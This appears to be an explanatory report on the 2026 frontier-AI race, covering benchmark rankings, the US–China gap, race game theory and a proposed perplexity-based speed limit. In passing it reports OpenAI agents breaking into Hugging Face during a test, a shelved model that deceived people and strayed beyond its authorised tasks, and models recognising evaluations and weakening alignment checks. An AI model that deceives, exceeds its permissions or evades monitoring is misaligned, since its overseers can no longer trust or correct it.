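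The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), on which Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra share first place. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

Scores from different versions of an index are not comparable. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 had 66 points on the Intelligence Index on September 1, 2026. Eight days later it had 53, and the firm's page for the model, *Claude Fable 5.1*, has since shown 50. The scores fell because the tests had become harder; the model was the same. Artificial Analysis makes the index harder when the best models get close to the top, and an earlier revision, in January, lowered the highest scores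 from 73 to 50 or less, as VentureBeat reported. Anyone who compared Fable 5.1's original 66 with Fable 5.2's 65 would wrongly conclude that Anthropic's models had got worse.

Public rankings also leave out models that a company has built but not released, so the true leader at any moment may be a model that only its developer can use. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* notes that outsiders could not test Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it to the public. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was briefing officials in Washington about Astra while its best public model was still GPT-5.6 Sol, which did far worse than Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Astra went on sale within weeks.

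Price matters too, but a lower list price does not always mean cheaper work. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 at 20% below the price of GPT-6 Astra, according to *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026). Yet Kan and colleagues call Fable 5.2 expensive, and on GDPx OpenAI's models gave the best results for the money at almost every price. Companies charge by the amount of text a model processes and produces. In September, Fable 5.1 produced about three times as much text as Astra to finish the same tasks, and it cost $7.63 per task, compared with $3.26 for Astra.

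Other Western developers are well behind on the current index. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44 in Artificial Analysis' November results, and Raschka lists a score of 26 for Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral.

### How far behind is China?

Every model to have led the ECI since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year and fell to 6% in June 2026. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3%.

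The gap between the leader and a follower is more useful in months than in percentage points. As the best models approach the maximum score on a test, the leader runs out of room to pull away, so the percentage gap shrinks even if the follower is no closer to catching up. A customer can use the gap in months to estimate how long a Chinese model will take to match today's best American one. But if progress speeds up, a constant gap of seven months represents a growing difference in ability.

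The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on whether the benchmark data is public. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks to compare open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, with closed ones. The open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public data and eight to ten months on private ones. As with the ARC puzzles, training on material similar to the public benchmarks is a plausible explanation.

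Results from July 2026 support the idea that the gap is wider on less familiar problems. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index that month, two points behind GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). The difference between the two models was much clearer on the ARC puzzles. All index scores in the table are from the same version.

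| Model, July 2026 | Intelligence Index | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 59 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 57 | 94.5% | 60.4% | No score listed |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 54 | 87.2% | 52.6% | 0.32% |

Kimi K3 almost matched Sol on the 2019 puzzles but was 32 percentage points behind on the 2025 ones. Grok 4.5 had the same weakness, though its developer, xAI, is American and has no shortage of advanced chips. On this evidence, the divide is between the three leading developers and everyone else, not simply between two countries.

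ARC-AGI-3 results may exaggerate how far Chinese developers trail the leaders, because the DeepSeek model tested, V4.1 Flash, is small and cheap. It scored 3.26% in September and 5.81% in October, by which time the leaders were close to 100%. Scores for small American models vary widely, from 2.82% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 to 35.00% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A fair comparison would need a score for a Chinese developer's largest model. On ARC-AGI-2, DeepSeek's small model reached 78.1% in October, well above the far larger Kimi K3's score in July.

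### Open-weight models

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on the ECI, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

Most Chinese developers publish their models' parameters and charge much less than their foreign competitors. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, Luong (2026) argues that low prices and free downloads attract users, whose adaptations improve the models and so attract more users. By March 2026, developers had shared over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for such models.

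Kimi K3 is free to download, but it has 2.8 trillion parameters (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*) and needs hardware that few organisations own. Smaller models make the competition more serious. In August 2026 Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters and can run on a powerful desktop computer, scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, one point below a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion. Willison called it "truly astonishing". On ARC-AGI-2, though, Qwen scored 42.4% and the DeepSeek model 61.3%, so the near-tie on the index probably overstates what the smaller model can do.

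This competition limits how long the leading companies can charge a high price for an ability. It also makes new abilities hard to contain, because a developer cannot recall parameters that people have already copied. Even a model several months behind the leaders can do damage. For example, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

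### Chips, money, staff and data

A developer needs researchers, data, chips to train and run its models, and money to pay for the chips. In early 2026, FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranked five American developers on model quality, data, computing power, talent and use of AI in their own research. Google had the best average rank. It designs its own chips and has data from Search, YouTube and Gmail. Anthropic came last in data and computing power but first in everything else, and FutureSearch predicted that it would lead by the end of the year. That prediction has been right so far on the Intelligence Index. FutureSearch took Anthropic's success with so little data of its own as strong evidence that data matters less than people think.

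Talent is the least secure of these advantages, because researchers can leave. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left in 2026 with several colleagues to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate machine-learning research. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, moved to OpenAI. Researchers who leave take their experience with them, which is presumably one reason no company stays far ahead for long.

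AI companies' revenue has grown very quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue (what a company would earn in a year at its current rate) of $100 billion by July 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Anthropic's filing before its November sale of shares to the public showed third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

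The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic can meet its commitments only if it keeps growing quickly or raises much more money. OpenAI is in a similar position. Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) put OpenAI's long-term obligations at more than $1.4 trillion in February. In October, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quoted a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. Meta and Google can pay for AI with their advertising income, and xAI can draw on SpaceX for funding.

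Much of the money also circulates among the same firms. Developers buy chips and computing power from companies that invest in them, so a shortfall at one can spread to its suppliers and rivals. OpenAI, for example, relies heavily on chips from Nvidia, which had planned to invest $100 billion in it. Axios mentioned reports that the plan had stalled, but those reports were disputed. (Nvidia itself began looking for a new chief executive in November, after Jensen Huang resigned.)

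Chinese developers face a different problem because the United States restricts sales of the most advanced chips to China. They have partly got around this by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Some chips also reach China illegally. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth through Malaysia. This is small compared with the American companies' spending commitments.

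A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 targets the rented chips. Companies now need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Unnamed sources told The Business Times (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026) that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. That would probably widen the gap in months. But scarcity has also pushed Chinese companies to do more with less computing power, and Bloomberg Intelligence credits this efficiency with closing the distance in the first half of 2026.

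### When do forecasters expect AGI?

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because they refer to different milestones. The most carefully defined milestone is in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). To reach this milestone, a commercially available system must outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

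| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 90th-percentile professionals, as above | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Sentinel | Much better than the best human at every cognitive task | Median 2031 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

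The institute's dates apply only if a majority of its panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. Both groups gave this a median probability of 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Their answers therefore imply an overall chance of roughly 40% by 2050 (half of 80%), which would pass 50% in the late 2050s. These overall figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate questions.

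Different definitions cannot explain all the disagreement. The forecasting group Sentinel used a harder milestone than the institute did, requiring a system that beats the best person at every cognitive task, yet its median forecast is at least 16 years earlier. Even Sentinel's own forecasters, who worked together on the same question, had individual medians ranging from 2028 to 2050.

Past forecasts give some reason to expect AGI sooner than the institute's panel does. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that almost everyone had underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but assuming that their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months would have worked quite well. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.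 In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

Todd blames part of the error on how people extend a trend. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a two-point rise and adds two more points will guess much too low.

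The institute's survey also predates the models of the summer and autumn. But most of the forecasts that turned out too low were about benchmarks. The institute's definition of AGI requires strong performance in every non-physical occupation at a limited cost, and success in mathematics is weaker evidence about that.

The earliest dates have a different weakness in that they change quickly. In August 2026 the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought it likely in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. Their biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The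 forecasts moved by more than a year in three months, largely because of one uncertain estimate, and could move back as easily.

Forecasters have predicted AI's effects on the economy more accurately than its technical progress. Most of those Todd examined expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by October 2026, and there had been none.

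## Why do developers race, and does racing make AI less safe?

In September 2026, leading figures at the two top-ranked developers asked for the race to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead regardless of the consequences "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). A week later, Anthropic's chief executive made a similar appeal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Both companies released stronger models in November.

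### Reasons to race

The most obvious motive is money. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion in its leaked prospectus, while warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Spending commitments add to the pressure, because a company that has promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing can't easily go a year without a better product to sell.

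Another motive for racing is the belief that whoever builds human-level AI first will stay ahead for good. This belief rests mostly on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. If this process speeds up, a lead of a few months could grow until no rival can catch up.

Developers also distrust one another. Amodei argues that if careful companies held back, authoritarian governments might build the technology instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he adds that a responsible company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. However, this reasoning gives any developer that considers itself the most careful a reason to go faster.

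Governments have a similar worry about foreign rivals. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of how such motives affect safety. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

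A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone's capabilities are public and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, because winning pays 1 and the AI works with that probability. If the follower lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as

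s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, the follower could win by cutting its safety to 0.3, for an expected payoff of 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.3, so the follower has nothing to gain by cutting its safety. If the leader raised its safety to 0.8, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.5. Its expected payoff would then be just under 0.5, compared with 0.4 from losing, so it would lower its safety and overtake the leader.

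The same lead can therefore be perfectly safe or very dangerous, depending on how much the teams mind losing to each other. When the teams are tied, whichever team finishes first takes no precautions if there is any enmity between them. Closer races are more dangerous in this model, though nobody can convert a three-point lead on a benchmark index into a value of Δ.

### Why more information can raise the danger

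Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know only their own capability, and when they know nobody's, including their own. They draw each capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | Three teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
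| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 50% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 67% |

In every column, the race is safest when the teams know nothing. If a team that knows nothing cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But with n equally matched teams, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en). In the first column this equals 1, so both teams take full precautions.

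When teams know each other's capability, a team with a rival just behind it knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and they seldom win unless every team is weak.

More information does not always increase the danger, although the paper's abstract suggests that it does. In the last column, where enmity is moderate and skill matters little, making everyone's capability public is safer than letting each team know only its own. Adding teams doesn't always increase the danger either. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, having more teams makes a weak and reckless winner less likely.

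AI developers today are closest to the public case, since benchmark results appear within days of a release, though each company also knows about its own unreleased models. The model's results seem to favor secrecy, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can interfere with the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

### Is there one prize?

In the model, the race has a single finish line, and nothing after it matters. The AI market has not worked like this so far. The leader changes every few months, followers catch up, and companies in second and third place earn billions. If second place still pays well, losing is less harmful, which means lower enmity in the model. People who expect recursive self-improvement reply that the past is a poor guide because only the final race matters.

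*To regulate or not* (2019) models the race as a series of rounds instead. In each round, safe teams spend resources on safety and advance at normal speed, while unsafe teams skip this, move faster and risk a disaster that falls mainly on themselves. A team that follows the safety rules half the time runs the risk only half the time. This is closer to how companies work, since they make many safety decisions and can change course midway.

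*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a two-player race experiment that compared three possible influences on people's choices: the level of risk, their own attitude to risk, and their position in the race. As the title indicates, falling behind pushed players towards unsafe development. If companies behave similarly, the developers just behind the leaders deserve as much scrutiny as the leaders. An experiment with individual players is only modest evidence about companies, which have lawyers, boards and customers.

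Another assumption is that safety only slows a team down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) agrees that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier, and adds that racing takes time and money away from safety research. Amodei thinks there is also a "race to the top". When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is describing a strategy that benefits his own company, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that recruits and customers can see. It is less plausible for something like an extra month of internal testing, because outsiders wouldn't know if a company skipped it.

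### Would everyone rather slow down?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, each side prefers to slow down if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race.

The payoffs from *Racing to the Precipice* can show which game applies. If two evenly matched teams both take full precautions, each wins half the time and expects 1 − e/2, where e is what a team loses if its rival wins. A team that races while the other is careful wins for certain but causes a disaster with probability r, so it expects 1 − r. Racing alone is therefore better than slowing down together only if r is less than e/2.

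| Enmity | Racing alone is attractive if the chance of disaster is below |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 10% |

Below these thresholds, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each team would gain by breaking an agreement not to race, so the agreement needs penalties. Above them, the game is a trust dilemma, and each team mainly needs good evidence that the other is keeping the agreement. In both games, a team that expects its rival to race should race too if the rival's AI would be no safer than its own.

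Two governments could thus agree about the danger and still disagree about whether to race. An official who believes that nothing else matters if China gets ahead has an enmity close to 1 and would accept almost a 50% risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* likewise warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

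Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, presents a trust dilemma. They start from the assumption that motivates the race, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, a country falling behind has a strong reason to attack or sabotage the leader before it finishes. A rushed project is also more likely to lose control of its system, and one that succeeds would give a few people enough power to threaten democracy at home. A government that expects superintelligence to bring such an advantage should therefore fear the race. This argument depends on both governments taking the dangers seriously. A government that trusts its own engineers to keep control will put r close to zero, and for that government the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

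Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh objected earlier, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), that talk of a race helps to create one. When a government announces that it must win, officials abroad reasonably conclude that it will not hold back, and they speed up their own programmes. This can happen even if neither side was already racing, and it makes cooperation on safety harder to propose. In the model, such talk raises e. The argument was probably more useful in 2018 than it is now, because Chinese and American companies are competing for the same customers and a change of language would not end that. It could still affect how much risk governments accept.

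Bessent argues against a pause by saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is a sound argument against the US stopping alone and indefinitely, but a weaker one against a short slowdown. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, so a shorter delay would shrink the American lead without ending it, unless China also stole the work done in the meantime. Bessent's only argument against a joint slowdown is his prediction that China would refuse, and there is little evidence on whether it would. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. That is a start, but reporting incidents is far easier to agree on than limiting development.

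Amodei wants AI progress to slow but rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks the case for slowing down is much stronger than it was in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so there was little to learn from studying them. Today's models can do both, and he thinks an extra year or two of research on them, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

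### What the developers have done

The companies' conduct supports both sides of the argument. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and critics cited this decision in the open letter described in The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Dropping such a promise while rivals are close behind is roughly what the model predicts.

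In the most serious known accident, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in the summer. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over much of the internet.

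OpenAI then slowed down. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its top models "at a real competitive cost", Altman and Brockman wrote on November 30, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Later in September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to poor results on alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The model deceived people more often and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

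The model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts almost no precautions in a very close race, so these decisions are evidence against its most extreme version. One reason may be that accidents hurt business even when they are far from catastrophic. Both of OpenAI's decisions followed a specific failure that the company could see. General worry has had less effect. In early September Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Within days, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported OpenAI's figure that AI agents did three days of work for every day of work by its human researchers.

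Some employees have concluded that their companies will not stop in time. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that the danger was real and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger believes that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) says that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. The resignations are good evidence that informed people are alarmed, but they don't establish that competition is the cause,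 since a company without rivals could also be careless.

The companies' lobbying is another reason for doubt. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, even as its staff called for restraint. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself and observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it.

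Self-regulation is nonetheless the main arrangement in the United States so far. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that calls for internal controls, outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), so it does little to reassure a company that suspects its rivals of cheating.

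### A speed limit based on perplexity

Calls for a slowdown grew in November. In *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, Kahn (2026) gives two reasons: METR estimated that research at Anthropic had sped up, and an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. That month, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed a way for developers to set a common limit.

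Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, with lower values meaning better predictions. As the model reads a passage, it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity, where e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

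OpenAI measures this on its own unpublished code, which it keeps out of the training data. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, gives the scores for the older models. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms, the usual convention.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI links to this level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 |
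| 0.76 | 2.14 | Models begin to solve open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

Pachocki does not know what the next abilities will be. He expects models at that level to be better at recognising when someone is testing them, and the main methods of checking their alignment to work less well. One such method is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. He proposes that developers commit not to cross a first limit until they have reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to that method. They would then agree on the next limit. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the proposal at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

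Perplexity has some advantages for this purpose. OpenAI has tracked it since at least 2019, whereas benchmarks become useless once models reach the top score. It also captures improvements in algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026) accepts that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training.

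The most important objection to a limit on loss is that it covers only the first stage of training, pretraining, and misses reinforcement learning, in which the developer has the model attempt tasks and rewards good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1, which had much more reinforcement learning, scores 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. Kaplan's figures, as given in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, also show that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but a capability score of only 137, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

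OpenAI's published figures also support this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss, though they were released almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the progress between the two models.

Kaplan also fears that such a limit would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

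### What verification would need

The companies' current scores are not comparable, because each is based on the company's own private code and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a word, each with a total loss of 2 on it. If one treats the word as a single token and the other splits it in two, their losses per token are 2 and 1. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would seem closer to a fixed limit. Companies could easily fix this part of the problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters and all using the same test text.

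Cheating is harder to prevent. Developers usually want high benchmark scores, but a developer under a limit wants its model to look worse than it is. Kaplan thinks a company could change its training to raise the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Keeping the test text secret would stop a company from sabotaging its score on that text alone, but not from raising its loss on text in general. To detect this, evaluators would have to compare the score with what the finished model can do.

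They would also have to know which models exist. An unreleased model proved the Riemann hypothesis, and tests of public products would not have revealed that model. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company with the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors work inside some banks. Anthropic has committed to this and begun doing it. But according to Kahn, Anthropic did not let METR assess how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, and METR could not publish the company's own estimate of its progress on algorithms. Both pieces of information would matter to a rival deciding whether to trust an agreement.

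Someone would also have to decide when the safety milestone had been reached. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. He would rather cap computing power or delay the release of new models, because algorithms would keep improving under a limit on capability, and a company could jump ahead as soon as the limit ended. However, more efficient algorithms gradually weaken a cap on computing power.

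Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the scores also gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. In most versions of the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, that kind of information raises the danger, but the model assumes that teams cannot make agreements. If they can, measurements that everyone trusts let each side see that the other is holding back, so the same information could make the race less dangerous.

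Any agreement among American companies would probably need the government's help, since Amodei warns that some forms of coordination are legally difficult. It would also leave out Chinese developers, and DeepSeek and Moonshot are unlikely to let evaluators from METR work in their offices. If the American companies stayed at an agreed limit for longer than the several months by which China lags, they would need another way to find out whether Chinese companies had crossed it.

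## Will AI research be automated before other work?

The belief that one company could win the race permanently depends on AI taking over AI researchers' work. These researchers think of ways to improve a model, write the code to try them, run experiments on many chips and decide what to try next. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI to do all of this, though not in 2026. In May, Clark (2026) wrote in *Automating AI Research* that a model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least for models less capable than the best ones.

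### Why AI research could come early

AI research happens on computers, so an agent can read and change the code, start an experiment and look at the result without a robot body or a meeting with a customer.

Many results in AI research can also be scored. Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. As with mathematics, a developer can train a model directly on such tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* cites AI's strength at software tasks with checkable results as one reason to expect faster AI progress in 2026 than in 2025.

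AI developers also know AI research better than any other job. To automate insurance claims, a developer has to learn how claims handlers work and get data from insurers. For AI research, it already has the code, the records of past experiments and hundreds of experts who can judge the output. The reward is also larger than the revenue from an AI that handles claims, because an AI that does research improves the next model, which the developer can then sell to insurers.

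These reasons apply best to the parts of the job that resemble programming. They are weaker for deciding which ideas deserve months of work.

### The feedback loop

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes recursive self-improvement as a loop. Better models do more research work, which adds to the total research effort. That effort also includes the computing power for experiments. More effort in turn produces better models.

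The loop doesn't guarantee that progress will speed up, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as good does twice as much research per month. Suppose also that each doubling of software quality takes d times as much research as the one before. The time per doubling is then multiplied by d/2 each round. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones take:

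| d | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 18 months | 27 months | 40.5 months |

Progress accelerates only if d is below 2, meaning that each round of better software adds more research capacity than the rising difficulty of new ideas uses up. If d stayed at 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Some limit would have to stop this, but software might improve enormously first.

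The research group Forethought tried to estimate whether AI progress would accelerate once AI did the research, even with a fixed amount of computing power. It compared how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown, and found that the software had probably improved faster. In Forethought's model, this means that progress would accelerate. But researchers also got many more chips over the same years, which may explain some of the software improvement.

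### Computing power for experiments

A researcher with a good idea still has to test it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by people and AI. If labour doubles while computing power stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, instead of 2. Progress would then accelerate only if d were below 1.46. With d at 1.5, the second, third and fourth doublings would take 12.3, 12.6 and 12.9 months, so progress would slow slightly instead of accelerating as in the first row of the table.

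Better software might loosen this limit by letting the same chips run more experiments. But Davidson points out that some algorithms may only show their value at a large scale. A company that couldn't increase the size of its training runs would not benefit from these algorithms, however many small experiments it ran.
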